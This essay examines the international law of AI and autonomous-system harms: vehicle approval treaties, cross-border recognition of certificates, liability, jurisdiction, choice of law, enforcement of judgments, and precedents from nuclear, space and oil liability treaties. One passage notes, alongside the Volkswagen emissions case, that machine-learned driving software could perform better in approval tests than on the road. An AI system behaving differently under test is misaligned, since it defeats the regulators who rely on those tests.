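Suppose a German laboratory measures a delivery robot's stopping distance. Japan could accept the measurement and still decide for itself whether the distance is short enough. Accepting a German certificate would take more trust, because Japan would then rely on a German authority's decision that the robot meets a standard the two countries share. Japan could go further still by treating German rules as equivalent to its own and admitting the robot even where the rules differ.

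Equivalence can end abruptly when one side changes its rules. Until May 2021, the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's certificates for medical devices because Swiss law matched EU law. The EU then introduced new rules, and a wider political dispute kept the two sides from updating their agreement. Although their devices had not changed, Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU.

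### The two UN agreements on vehicles

Under a 1958 UN agreement, a manufacturer submits a type of vehicle or part to one country's approval authority, which checks it against a UN Regulation, such as a technical standard for brakes. The manufacturer then certifies that every unit it sells is identical to the approved type. Under the current text (United Nations, 2016), every other country that applies the Regulation must let the product onto its market without requiring further tests, documents or markings. OICA's *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015), a guide from the carmakers' international association, calls this recognition the "cornerstone" of the agreement because manufacturers don't have to retest the same part for each export market.

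Members choose which Regulations to apply and can drop one on a year's notice. If a country finds that approved brakes don't meet the Regulation, it tells the authority that approved them, and it may ban their sale until the manufacturer fixes the problem. If the problem isn't fixed within three months, the authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. This deadline can be extended to up to six months if no other member objects. The safeguard only covers products that fail the Regulation, so a country that thinks the Regulation itself is too weak has to persuade the other members to amend it, or give notice and stop applying it.

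A second agreement, from 1998, produces common rules but doesn't provide for countries to recognize each other's approvals. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member is expected to begin putting a new global rule into its national law, in whole or in part, and to give written reasons if it decides it can't. A Chinese carmaker that meets the global rule therefore still has to satisfy American law before selling in America.

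The United States could not easily join the 1958 system because it does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator investigates and orders recalls afterwards, so there is no American approval for Germany to accept.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations* lists the EU, Britain, Japan, Russia and Kazakhstan among the members of the 1958 agreement, but not China, the United States or Canada. Those three belong to the 1998 agreement, whose 40 parties also include the EU, Britain, Japan, Russia and India, according to the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*. Vietnam joined the 1958 agreement in 2023 but declared that no Regulation bound it, and it has not joined the 1998 agreement. Membership doesn't follow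 the legal traditions. Russia is, at least on paper, in the 1958 agreement's recognition system with Germany and Britain, while China and the United States are outside it.

### Automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules on automated driving under both agreements. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the software's life, record safety data and keep reporting on performance after sale. The software must drive at least as well as a competent human.

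As of December 2026, no authority can issue an approval under draft Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July, and under the 1958 agreement they will be considered to have adopted it after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The version under the 1998 agreement needs no such waiting period, but it has no effect on a manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. China is already diverging somewhat from the common draft. Its delegate told a UN working group that the Chinese regulation would build on that draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

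The common rules leave much to judgement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global text required driving that "shall not cause a collision" but set no numerical performance requirements. Japan's delegate said that both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring, safety management and a "safety case", the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe.

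This is sensible for software that will meet situations nobody thought to test, but it makes recognition harder to justify. Two authorities that read the same safety case may disagree, whereas two laboratories that measure a stopping distance should get nearly the same number. Under the 1958 agreement, the second authority still has to accept the first one's conclusion. Manufacturers can choose where to apply, which gives them a reason to look for the most lenient authority. The receiving authority may also not be able to spot a mistake. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements would apply to authorities that only receive approvals, Britain answered that they would apply only to those that grant them.

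Brakes work the same way in every country, but an automated driving system has to follow traffic rules that differ between countries. For the existing Regulation on automated lane keeping, Germany wants authorities to inform their foreign counterparts before approving a system meant for those countries' roads, and to provide evidence that it can follow the local rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*). A related proposal would give the foreign authorities at least 30 days' notice. The associations of carmakers and suppliers oppose compulsory notice, though they would share a list of the territories whose rules the system can follow, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Thirty days is a short time to check whether a system can follow local rules, but it would give authorities some warning before the cars arrive.

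Countries could instead reserve the right to add local requirements. Some older Regulations allow this, and in 2015 a UN working group tried to stop the practice from spreading because it undermines recognition (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend Article 3 of the draft revision 3* (2015)). The experts on automated driving have listed the recognition provisions for review, according to working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The international motoring federation regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

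None of this applies to the delivery robot, because Draft Regulation No. 185 covers only cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, expert groups concluded only that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need a category in future.

### What approvals of other AI systems check

The EU can let foreign bodies assess AI systems, but only against EU rules. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body outside the EU may do the work of an EU-authorised one if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. A laboratory in Tokyo could then certify a Japanese system against European rules on health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU already has such agreements with Japan and several other countries, but negotiators wrote them for products such as radio equipment.

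The matter is not urgent, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems will generally assess their own systems, so Article 39 will matter mostly for regulated products and some biometric systems.

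Vietnam's AI law is modelled closely enough on the European one that Vietnam and the EU could plausibly recognise each other's safety approvals. Article 32 commits the state to promoting "the recognition of conformity assessment results", in the translation published by Việt Nam News. This is a diplomatic aim and does not oblige any official to accept a foreign certificate.

In Russia, the tests for "sovereign" and "national" models mainly concern control. Denuo explains that the developer must be a company in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens without a second nationality, hold more than half the votes. The developer must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and officials are to verify that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian moral values". A national model may build on foreign open-source models such as Qwen or DeepSeek, but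 a sovereign one must be reproducible from the start of its training. A foreign safety certificate could not replace these tests, because even a safe model from a German company would fail the ownership requirement.

Russia has been more interested in exporting its approvals than in accepting other countries'. According to KKMP, the ministry's March 2026 draft would have created a register of "trusted" models that met the security services' requirements, and promoted a Russian-led "single space" of trusted technologies abroad. The legislature dropped the register.

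China's main checks before launch concern content. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the internet regulator and, in some cases, undergo a security assessment (Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*). China's ethics reviews, which began in March 2026, are closer to safety checks. A company's own committee conducts most of them, but outside experts may have to review highly autonomous systems in safety-critical uses. A German regulator might learn something from such a review, but it couldn't learn from an algorithm filing whether a robot can stop in time.

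The United States has no general approval for AI models that another country could recognise, and has relied partly on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test the safety of their models before release, partly with independent experts. These tests do not lead to a certificate, but a foreign regulator could read the results, if the company shared them, and decide for itself what they prove.

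For general AI, accepting individual test results therefore looks more realistic than accepting whole approvals. A European authority could use a Chinese laboratory's collision data without taking a view on Chinese content rules.

### What an approval is worth in court

Even where two countries recognise the same certificate, their courts may give it different effects once someone is hurt.

| Claim | Effect of a valid approval |
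|---|---|
| Russia, against the possessor of a robot | None |
| Vietnam, against the deployer of a high-risk system | None |
| Germany, against the keeper of a car | None |
| France, against a manufacturer | No defence in itself |
| England, against a manufacturer | Strong evidence that the product was not defective |
| China, against a chatbot provider | Evidence of care |
| Florida, against a manufacturer | Presumption of no defect, for federal and state rules only |
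| United States, medical device with full federal review | Usually bars the claim |

The last row comes from *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. Federal officials had examined the device in depth before it went on sale, and the US Supreme Court held that this barred his claims under state law. Most AI diagnostic software has gone through a lighter review that compares it with an existing device, and in 1996 the court allowed claims over devices reviewed this way. Under a federal statute, meeting a car safety standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, though a claim can still fail if it conflicts with the standard's purpose.

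Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it met the federal or state rules designed to prevent that kind of harm. A Japanese approval would not give a manufacturer this presumption, even if the Japanese test was stricter.

Under the French Civil Code, a producer may be liable for a defect even if the product met existing standards or had official authorisation. Under the EU's new product liability directive, compliance excuses a manufacturer only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. English judges give approvals more weight. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a man whose artificial hip had broken lost his claim partly because the implant met the relevant standards.

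An approval does not affect the main claim in Russia or Vietnam. In Russia the possessor still pays, and in Vietnam the deployer pays even if it complied with the rules. Russia's failed bill would have allowed a complete defence that required both legal compliance and exhaustive precautions.

It is less clear how these rules treat a foreign approval. Members of the 1958 agreement must treat a vehicle approved in another member country as conforming to the relevant part of their own law. An English judge would therefore probably give a Japanese approval as much weight as a British one, though the agreement governs market access and its main provisions contain no rule on compensation. The approval also covers only the vehicle type, so it does not prove that a particular car left the production line without a defect, such as a loose sensor.

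A victim might also sue the certifier. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, and because PIP was bankrupt, many women sued TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017, although it later accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable. A Paris appeal court held TÜV negligent in 2021. The certificate had been valid throughout the EU, but TÜV's liability depended on where the women sued.

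### Does recognition need common liability rules?

The 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations is the best evidence that countries can rely on each other's safety approvals without having similar liability rules. Its members include Germany, where a car's keeper is strictly liable, Britain, where a pedestrian hit by an ordinary car has to prove negligence, and Russia, where liability rests on the car being a "source of increased danger". New Zealand replaced most personal injury lawsuits with a public compensation scheme in 1974, and still accepted 36 UN Regulations when it joined the agreement in 2001. These very different liability rules have not stopped the members from trading cars.

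One country can accept another's safety approval because the approval determines whether a car may be sold, while each country's courts, insurers or public funds deal with accidents on its roads. The new rules on automated driving seem likely to keep this separation. Under a proposal for the official guidance, authorities would use the monitoring process to handle collisions that happen after a car is sold, taking into account the law of the country where the collision happened.

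The approval of a conventional car seldom affects who pays for an accident, because the usual cause is a driver's mistake. When software drives, the authority that approves the car is in effect approving the driver. Manufacturers will rely on that approval in far more lawsuits, and a wrong approval will matter much more.

Suppose an authority in one country approves driving software without noticing a flaw, and the flaw causes €10 million of injuries in another country that recognised the approval. If the second country holds keepers strictly liable, their insurers pay and then have a reason to press the regulator to act. If its courts treat the approval as a complete defence, the injured people bear the €10 million, and the manufacturer and the authority may lose nothing. A country whose courts give approvals more weight should therefore be more careful about whose approvals it accepts.

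Recognizing another country's approvals also removes a second check. In 2015 American regulators, who do not accept European approvals, announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. European authorities had approved cars with similar software. Driving software trained by machine learning could also perform better in an approval test than on the road, even if nobody designed it to cheat.

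States could deal with most of this without agreeing on whether liability should be strict or based on fault. A recognition agreement could provide that an approval never rules out compensation, much as American law does for car safety standards. Manufacturers would lose a defence in some places, but they could still use the approval as evidence that they took care.

The agreement could also help victims obtain evidence. Under the 1958 agreement, an authority that approves a vehicle must, on request, send other members the information behind its decision. An injured pedestrian has no such right, though the safety case may be the most useful document in a claim over driving software. Her country's authority could request it and pass it to the court, with the same trade-secret protection that courts already give a manufacturer's files.

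## Which law governs cross-border harm, and will the judgment be enforced?

The pedestrian whose hip the delivery robot broke could not make the foreign developer pay, although the developer was responsible for half the harm. To collect, she would need a court with power over the developer, a law under which she wins, and a second court willing to enforce the judgment where the developer keeps its money. Even if she won in the first court, she could receive nothing from the developer if the second refused to enforce the judgment.

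### Which court will hear the claim?

No worldwide treaty settles which country's courts may hear an accident claim. Gan's *Introductory Note to the Conference Summary of the Symposium* recounts ten years of failed negotiations in The Hague over a treaty on both jurisdiction and judgments.

Within the EU, a victim can sue a developer in the developer's home country or where the harmful event occurred. Since 1976 the EU's Court of Justice has read the second option to cover both the place of the careless act and the place of the harm, so a pedestrian hit in Berlin can sue a French developer there. If the developer is Chinese or American, German national rules apply and lead to much the same result.

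American courts can be less generous to their own residents. In 2001 an English-built metal-cutting machine severed four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, which had sold through a distributor and had not directed its business at the state. A foreign developer whose model reaches Arizona in a robot made by another company could try the same argument.

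Victims can also sue where the developer is based. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports 41 lawsuits in California by families, survivors, the province and the school district. They allege that OpenAI should have warned police after its safety system flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.

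OpenAI argued that British Columbia was the better place for a trial because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual claimants answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs.

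*Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981) weakens that second argument. In that case, which arose from the crash of an American-built plane in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that less favourable foreign law should ordinarily carry little weight. It made an exception for remedies so poor that they amount to no remedy, which might cover an award limited to funeral costs. The lawsuits were still in California on 5 December, when a judge ordered the release of the shooter's chats, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

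In Ontario, OpenAI argued the reverse, that an American court should hear a copyright claim by Canadian news publishers. In November, the province's Court of Appeal kept the case in Ontario, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

Before sending a case abroad, a judge can get the defendant to accept the foreign court's authority. A Los Angeles court did this in 1995, after a Robinson helicopter crashed in China. The Chinese claimants won about $6.5 million in Hubei in 2004, and an American court enforced the judgment in 2009, fifteen years after the crash. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* describes this as a leading early example of a Chinese judgment enforced abroad.

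### Which country's law applies?

A court that hears the case may have to apply another country's law. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which Britain kept after Brexit, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. A German court would therefore judge a Shanghai developer under German law, and the pedestrian would benefit from joint liability. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law normally applies instead.

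Article 5 governs claims over defective products. It applies the law of the first of these countries where the product was marketed: the victim's home country, the country where the product was acquired, or the country where the damage occurred. A manufacturer that could not reasonably have foreseen the product being marketed in that country can rely on the law of its own country.

Suppose a delivery firm's robot injures a tourist from Hamburg in Rome, and the manufacturer also sells that robot in Germany. German law governs her claim against the manufacturer, but Italian law governs her claim against the delivery firm. Under Article 20 of the Rome II Regulation, the company that pays her can claim a share from the other under the law that governed its own liability to her, so which company pays first can affect how they divide the loss.

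Article 17 requires the court to consider, as a matter of fact and where appropriate, the safety rules in force where the defendant acted. The Shanghai developer could point out that it had followed Chinese testing rules, but the court would still decide under German law whether it had been careful enough. If the Chinese rules were stricter and the developer had broken them, the pedestrian could use that as evidence of carelessness. The article matters much less under strict liability.

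The European Parliament's October 2020 proposal on AI liability used a simpler test, the place of harm. In *Forward to the Past*, von Hein considered this a step backwards from Rome II. Under the proposal, for example, the Hamburg tourist could not have sued the manufacturer under the law she knows.

Russian and Chinese courts give product victims more choice.

| Court | Ordinary accident claim | Defective product |
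|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain | Law of the place of damage | Usually the victim's home, if the product was marketed there |
| Russia | Law of the place of the act; the place of harm is possible if the defendant should have foreseen harm there | Victim chooses the defendant's home, her own home, or where the goods were bought or the service provided |
| China | Law of the place of the tort, unless the parties share a home country or agree on a law afterwards | Victim's home, unless she chooses the defendant's home or the place of damage |
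| Most US states | Law of the place with the most significant relationship to the dispute | Usually the same test |

Russia's choice-of-law rule for product liability, Article 1221 of the Civil Code, also covers services, so a victim need not show that software is a product. A Moscow pedestrian hit by a delivery firm's German-made robot could probably choose German law, which would give her a strict liability claim against the manufacturer that she does not have under Russian law. The manufacturer could block a choice of Russian law by proving that it could not have foreseen the product reaching Russia, but it could not use this defense against a choice of German law.

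Article 45 of China's 2010 choice-of-law statute has a similar rule. If the manufacturer does no relevant business in the victim's home country, the court applies the law of the manufacturer's main place of business or of the place of damage. For violations of personality rights online, such as a chatbot's false accusation, Article 46 applies the law of the victim's home country.

About ten American states, including Georgia and Alabama, still apply the law of the place of injury. California compares the interests of the places involved and applies the law of the one whose policy would otherwise suffer more. So even if the Tumbler Ridge families keep their cases in California, the judge could apply British Columbia's limits on damages. A helpful precedent for the families is *Hurtado v Superior Court* (1974), in which California's Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican cap on damages of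 less than $2,000 to the death of a Mexican man, because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants. But that accident happened in California, which made the choice easier.

### Where does a cloud service cause damage?

If an autonomous system run from the cloud breaks someone's hip on the pavement, the harm occurs there, wherever the servers are. Where the developer acted is uncertain, because it may have written the code in London, trained the model in Texas and run it from Dublin. A Russian court applying the general rule would have to pick one of these places or turn to the law of the place of harm.

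When the harm is financial, even the place of damage is uncertain. Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian company empties a Hamburg saver's account at a bank in Luxembourg. The damage could be located in Luxembourg, where the money was taken, or in Hamburg, where the saver is left poorer. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian who had lost money held in a German account could not sue in Austria merely because his other assets were there. That ruling suggests Luxembourg, but later cases have also considered other circumstances. The European Commission has acknowledged complaints about the uncertainty, according to *The European Commission Issues Its Report* (2025), from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL).

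For misuse of personal data, *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) would typically apply the law of the country where the affected person lives. But Rome II excludes privacy claims, and it is disputed whether that exclusion covers data protection.

One faulty update could cause harm in several countries at once, and each claim might fall under a different law. EAPIL's *European Commission's Report on Rome II Published* (2025) notes that the Commission's review found that Rome II "generally works well" but listed simultaneous damage in many countries among the problems needing further study. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have narrowed some of the differences between laws within the EU, but the Commission completed its withdrawal with a notice on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments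 of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

### The Hague Judgments Convention

EU countries enforce one another's judgments almost automatically. Beyond the EU, the main multilateral treaty is the Hague Conference's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019). Parties to the convention must enforce eligible judgments without re-examining the merits.

The membership is still small. The status table of the Hague Conference (HCCH) lists the EU (without Denmark), Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra as members. Russia and the United States have signed but are not bound, and China has not signed. Joining would not guarantee relations with every member. Lexology's *Hague Judgments Convention* (2022) points out that the EU may refuse to be bound towards a new member.

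The Convention also helps victims less than its membership suggests. Under Article 5, a judgment for physical injury is eligible for enforcement if the act "directly causing" the harm occurred in the country that gave the judgment, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. An English delivery firm that sends robots through Berlin acts in Berlin, so a German judgment against it should qualify. An English developer that wrote the robots' faulty code in London probably acted in London, so a pedestrian injured in Berlin probably cannot use the Convention against it. The exceptions are if the developer has a German branch, accepts the German court's jurisdiction or meets another of the listed conditions.

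She could rely on English common law instead, but its rules are no more favourable. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), American workers harmed by asbestos had won a default judgment in Texas against an English company. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because the company had neither been present in the United States nor accepted the Texas court's jurisdiction. The pedestrian might do better to sue the developer in London from the start, and the court there would still apply German law.

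The Convention does not cover defamation, privacy or intellectual property, so it would not help someone whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal. It also excludes the carriage of passengers, so it probably covers a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi but not the passenger inside. A 2010 American statute bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too.

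### Chinese courts since 2022

For almost three decades, where no treaty applied, Chinese courts would enforce a foreign judgment only if courts in the country that issued it had already enforced a Chinese one. The Supreme People's Court set this test in 1994, in a case about a Japanese judgment. According to Gan, Chinese courts later refused judgments from Germany, Britain, Australia and the United States, among others.

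The court relaxed the test in conference minutes of January 2022. The test is now met if the foreign country's law would allow enforcement of a Chinese judgment, or if the two countries have reached an understanding or made a diplomatic commitment. Judges have followed the minutes. Chinese courts recognised 32 foreign judgments from 2016 to 2025, compared with two in each of the previous two decades, according to China Justice Observer figures cited by Transnational Litigation Blog.

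The Supreme People's Court gives a far higher figure of 972 foreign judgments in 2025 alone, according to the law firm JTN (2026). Divorces, which China Justice Observer leaves out, probably account for much of the gap. Neither figure is very informative about accident victims, since many of the cases involve businesses trying to collect debts.

Since 2024, Chinese procedural law has also required the foreign court to have an appropriate connection with the dispute. A Berlin court hearing a case about an accident in Berlin should easily meet that requirement. On this point, the pedestrian may find her judgment easier to enforce against a developer in Shanghai than against one in London, even though Britain is party to the Hague Convention and China is not. She must serve the court papers on the developer through official channels, because Chinese courts can refuse enforcement if she uses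 post or email.

A Moscow judgment has a more direct route to enforcement in China. Russia, France and Italy are among the 35 countries that have treaties with China on enforcing judgments, according to China Justice Observer.

### Russian judgments and sanctions

Russian courts generally require a treaty before they enforce a foreign judgment, though some have accepted reciprocity instead. Russia has treaties with China, Vietnam and most post-Soviet states, but not with Germany, Britain or the United States. Since 2020 a statute has also given Russian commercial courts exclusive jurisdiction over many disputes involving sanctioned Russian companies. If such a company objects to being sued in Berlin, Russian courts will probably refuse to enforce the resulting judgment.

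In December 2024 the EU barred its courts from enforcing Russian judgments based on that statute. An ordinary injury judgment from Moscow falls outside the ban, but Germany requires reciprocity, which is doubtful for Russia. Some Russian judgments have also damaged confidence in the rest. By October 2024, penalties against Google for blocking Russian broadcasters had reached about two undecillion roubles, a two followed by 36 zeros. In January 2025 England's High Court ordered the broadcasters not to enforce these judgments abroad.

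Sanctions can also make it harder for a European victim to collect damages. If the EU has frozen a Russian developer's assets, a pedestrian with a German judgment needs an official's permission to collect from them. EU rules allow officials to grant it, but applying adds another step and more delay.

### Punitive damages

If a manufacturer with all its assets in Germany owed the *Benavides* judgment, the claimants would probably collect only the $43 million in compensation out of the $243 million total. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensatory part of a Californian judgment but refused the punitive part. The Hague Convention permits the same division. Chinese courts may refuse whatever part of an award "significantly exceeds the actual loss", in the translation by China Justice Observer. French and Italian courts are more flexible and object mainly to disproportionate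 awards.

This is a serious problem for Weil's proposal to punish near-catastrophes with punitive damages, because a developer with all its assets in Germany or China could largely ignore an award that would worry an American developer.

### When the defendant is a state

If a foreign police force runs the robot, state immunity may block the pedestrian's claim. In most countries, foreign states are immune for sovereign acts such as policing but not for commercial ones such as operating taxis. China granted immunity for both until a new statute took effect in 2024. A separate state-owned company that sells or deploys robots commercially will seldom be immune.

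Britain, the United States and China all make an exception to state immunity for deaths and injuries on their own territory, but courts disagree about whether it covers harm caused by software operated from abroad. An American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected his claim because Ethiopia had not committed the whole wrong inside the United States. England's High Court interpreted the exception more broadly in 2022 and let a similar claim against Saudi Arabia proceed. An American injured by a robot that foreign officials steer from abroad might therefore have no claim at home, while an English victim would have one.

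A victim who wins a judgment against a state still cannot seize its embassies, military equipment or other property in public use. The Hague Convention does not affect immunity, and it excludes the activities of armed forces and law enforcement. A state may also declare that it will not apply the convention to judgments in cases to which it is a party, though the HCCH's table lists no such declaration.

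### What can contracts, insurance and arbitration do?

Companies that deal with one another can avoid most of these problems. A deployer can insist that the developer accept a particular law and court, provide a bank guarantee, or agree to arbitration. More than 170 states, including China, Russia, Vietnam and the United States, belong to the 1958 New York Convention on enforcing arbitral awards. Chinese courts enforced 108 foreign awards in 2025, according to JTN. They also protect arbitration clauses. *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2026) describes a court that refused to enforce an American default judgment because the parties had agreed to arbitrate.

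Russia enforces foreign arbitral awards less reliably than its membership in the New York Convention implies. In 2024 its Supreme Court refused to enforce a London arbitration award in favor of a German company, partly because it presumed that arbitrators from "unfriendly" countries were biased.

The pedestrian has no contract with any of these companies, so after the accident she could arbitrate or mediate only if the developer agreed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had walked away from mediation over Tumbler Ridge, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

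Insurance can do more for her. If the law lets her claim directly from a local insurer, as it usually does after car accidents, she can recover up to the policy limit without going to a foreign court. But the law doesn't require insurance for most delivery robots. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that private insurance has worked best where it is easy to identify the victims and measure their losses. Both are easy with a broken hip, but neither may be after a catastrophe across many countries.

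Contracts between the delivery firm and the developer help the injured person only where the local delivery firm is liable to her for the whole loss, as in Berlin or Moscow. The firm then pays her and pursues the developer using whatever guarantee or arbitration clause it negotiated. In Shanghai or Phoenix, she has to pursue the developer for its share herself, without the benefit of those terms.

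## What would an international liability regime for AI incidents have to settle?

States have already dealt with problems like the pedestrian's difficulty in collecting from a foreign developer. Their treaties set out who pays when a foreign reactor, satellite or oil tanker causes harm. The Soviet, Chinese and American governments joined some of these treaties and stayed out of others, and their choices are a fair guide to what they might accept for AI.

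### Reactors, satellites and tankers

Western European states signed the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 offered similar rules to the rest of the world. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable and channel all claims to it, so a victim can't sue the company that supplied a faulty valve. In return, a country may cap how much its operators owe. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security. Normally only courts in the country where the accident happened may hear claims, and the other member countries must enforce those courts' judgments.

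The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention on nuclear liability when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. It paid nothing to farmers abroad who could no longer sell their milk and livestock, and several Western governments compensated their own farmers instead. The United States belongs only to a later treaty, which adds public money from its members when the operator's money runs out. That treaty makes an exception for American law, which lets victims sue a supplier but has the operator's insurance pay.

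Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, the state that launches an object pays for the harm the object does, even if a private company owns it. Liability is strict for harm on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and depends on fault for collisions in space. The victim's government presents the claim through diplomats. If the two states can't settle the claim, a commission decides, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound. Soviet negotiators had opposed compulsory arbitration.

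In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Finding and removing the radioactive debris cost nearly C$14 million, according to *After the Fall*, an analysis of Canada's legal claims. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and asked for no interest. Negotiations took almost a year to begin. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of Canada's claim and a fifth of its costs. Under the protocol, included in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, the payment was in "full and final settlement", and the Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability.

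The claim also raised the question of what counts as damage. The convention covers injury and damage to property, but Canada's costs were mostly for searching empty land. In its statement of claim, which the Japanese space agency JAXA publishes with the protocol, Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making territory unfit for use. The settlement did not resolve that argument.

Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention* lists this as the only claim ever made under the convention. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one, and neither government made a claim. Fault is hard to prove in orbit because there are few traffic rules. Li argues in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that satellites that make their own decisions will strain the convention further, partly because it is unclear which state counts as the launching state.

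The oil treaties followed the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967. They make the ship's owner strictly liable up to a cap that depends on the ship's size, and they let victims claim directly from the owner's insurer. If this doesn't cover the damage, an international fund pays more, up to a combined total of roughly $280 million per spill in most member states. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund.

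| | Nuclear | Space | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Plant operator | Launching state | Ship's owner |
| Standard | Strict | Strict on the ground, fault in space | Strict |
| Cap | Usually | None | Yes |
| Pays next | Member states, under some treaties | Nobody | Industry-financed fund |
| Forum | Courts where the accident happened | Diplomacy, then a commission | Courts where the damage occurred |
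| Soviet Union or Russia | Vienna Convention since 2005 | Member since 1973 | In both the owner and fund treaties |
| China | Outside | Member since 1988 | In the owner treaty; the fund covers only Hong Kong |
| United States | In the supplementary treaty since 2008 | Member since 1973 | Outside |

The United States helped negotiate the oil treaties but never ratified them. Some American coastal states had laws with no cap on liability, which the treaties would have overridden, and their senators thought the international caps too low. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed its own statute, which still lets states impose additional liability and run their own funds (GovInfo, *Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, 1990). Under the statute, the ship's operator is liable alongside its owner, whereas the treaty protects the operator except in cases of wilful misconduct (UK P&I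 Club, *OPA 90 and CLC 92 compared*).

In the 1990 act, Congress declared that joining an international regime would be in the country's interest if it were "at least as effective as Federal and State laws". Before the act, the congressional auditor GAO had listed reduced American influence in maritime forums among the disadvantages of staying out. By June 2023, 146 other countries had joined the owner treaty, according to Mondaq. An AI treaty that overrode California's law to cap developers' liability would probably meet the same resistance.

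### What people have proposed for AI

Most proposed AI treaties focus on preventing accidents and include little on compensation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a broad framework convention with specific obligations on issues where states already agree. Governments could add a protocol on liability later. This approach is realistic about what governments will sign now, but victims might wait decades for compensation.

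Agibalova's *Legal status of artificial intelligence and legal liability* goes further and calls for states to standardise AI liability models globally. The nuclear conventions suggest that this is unnecessary, since their members agreed on common rules for reactors and kept their own rules for everything else.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the nuclear rules most closely. It proposes that developers of the most advanced models should bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would have to carry insurance, partly so that insurers would monitor them and press for better precautions. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) instead proposes guarantee schemes, like those that protect bank depositors, for harm that nobody could have foreseen, funded at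 least partly by the AI industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* draws on vaccine-injury schemes as well as nuclear law, but expresses doubt that states competing over AI will easily agree to share the losses it causes.

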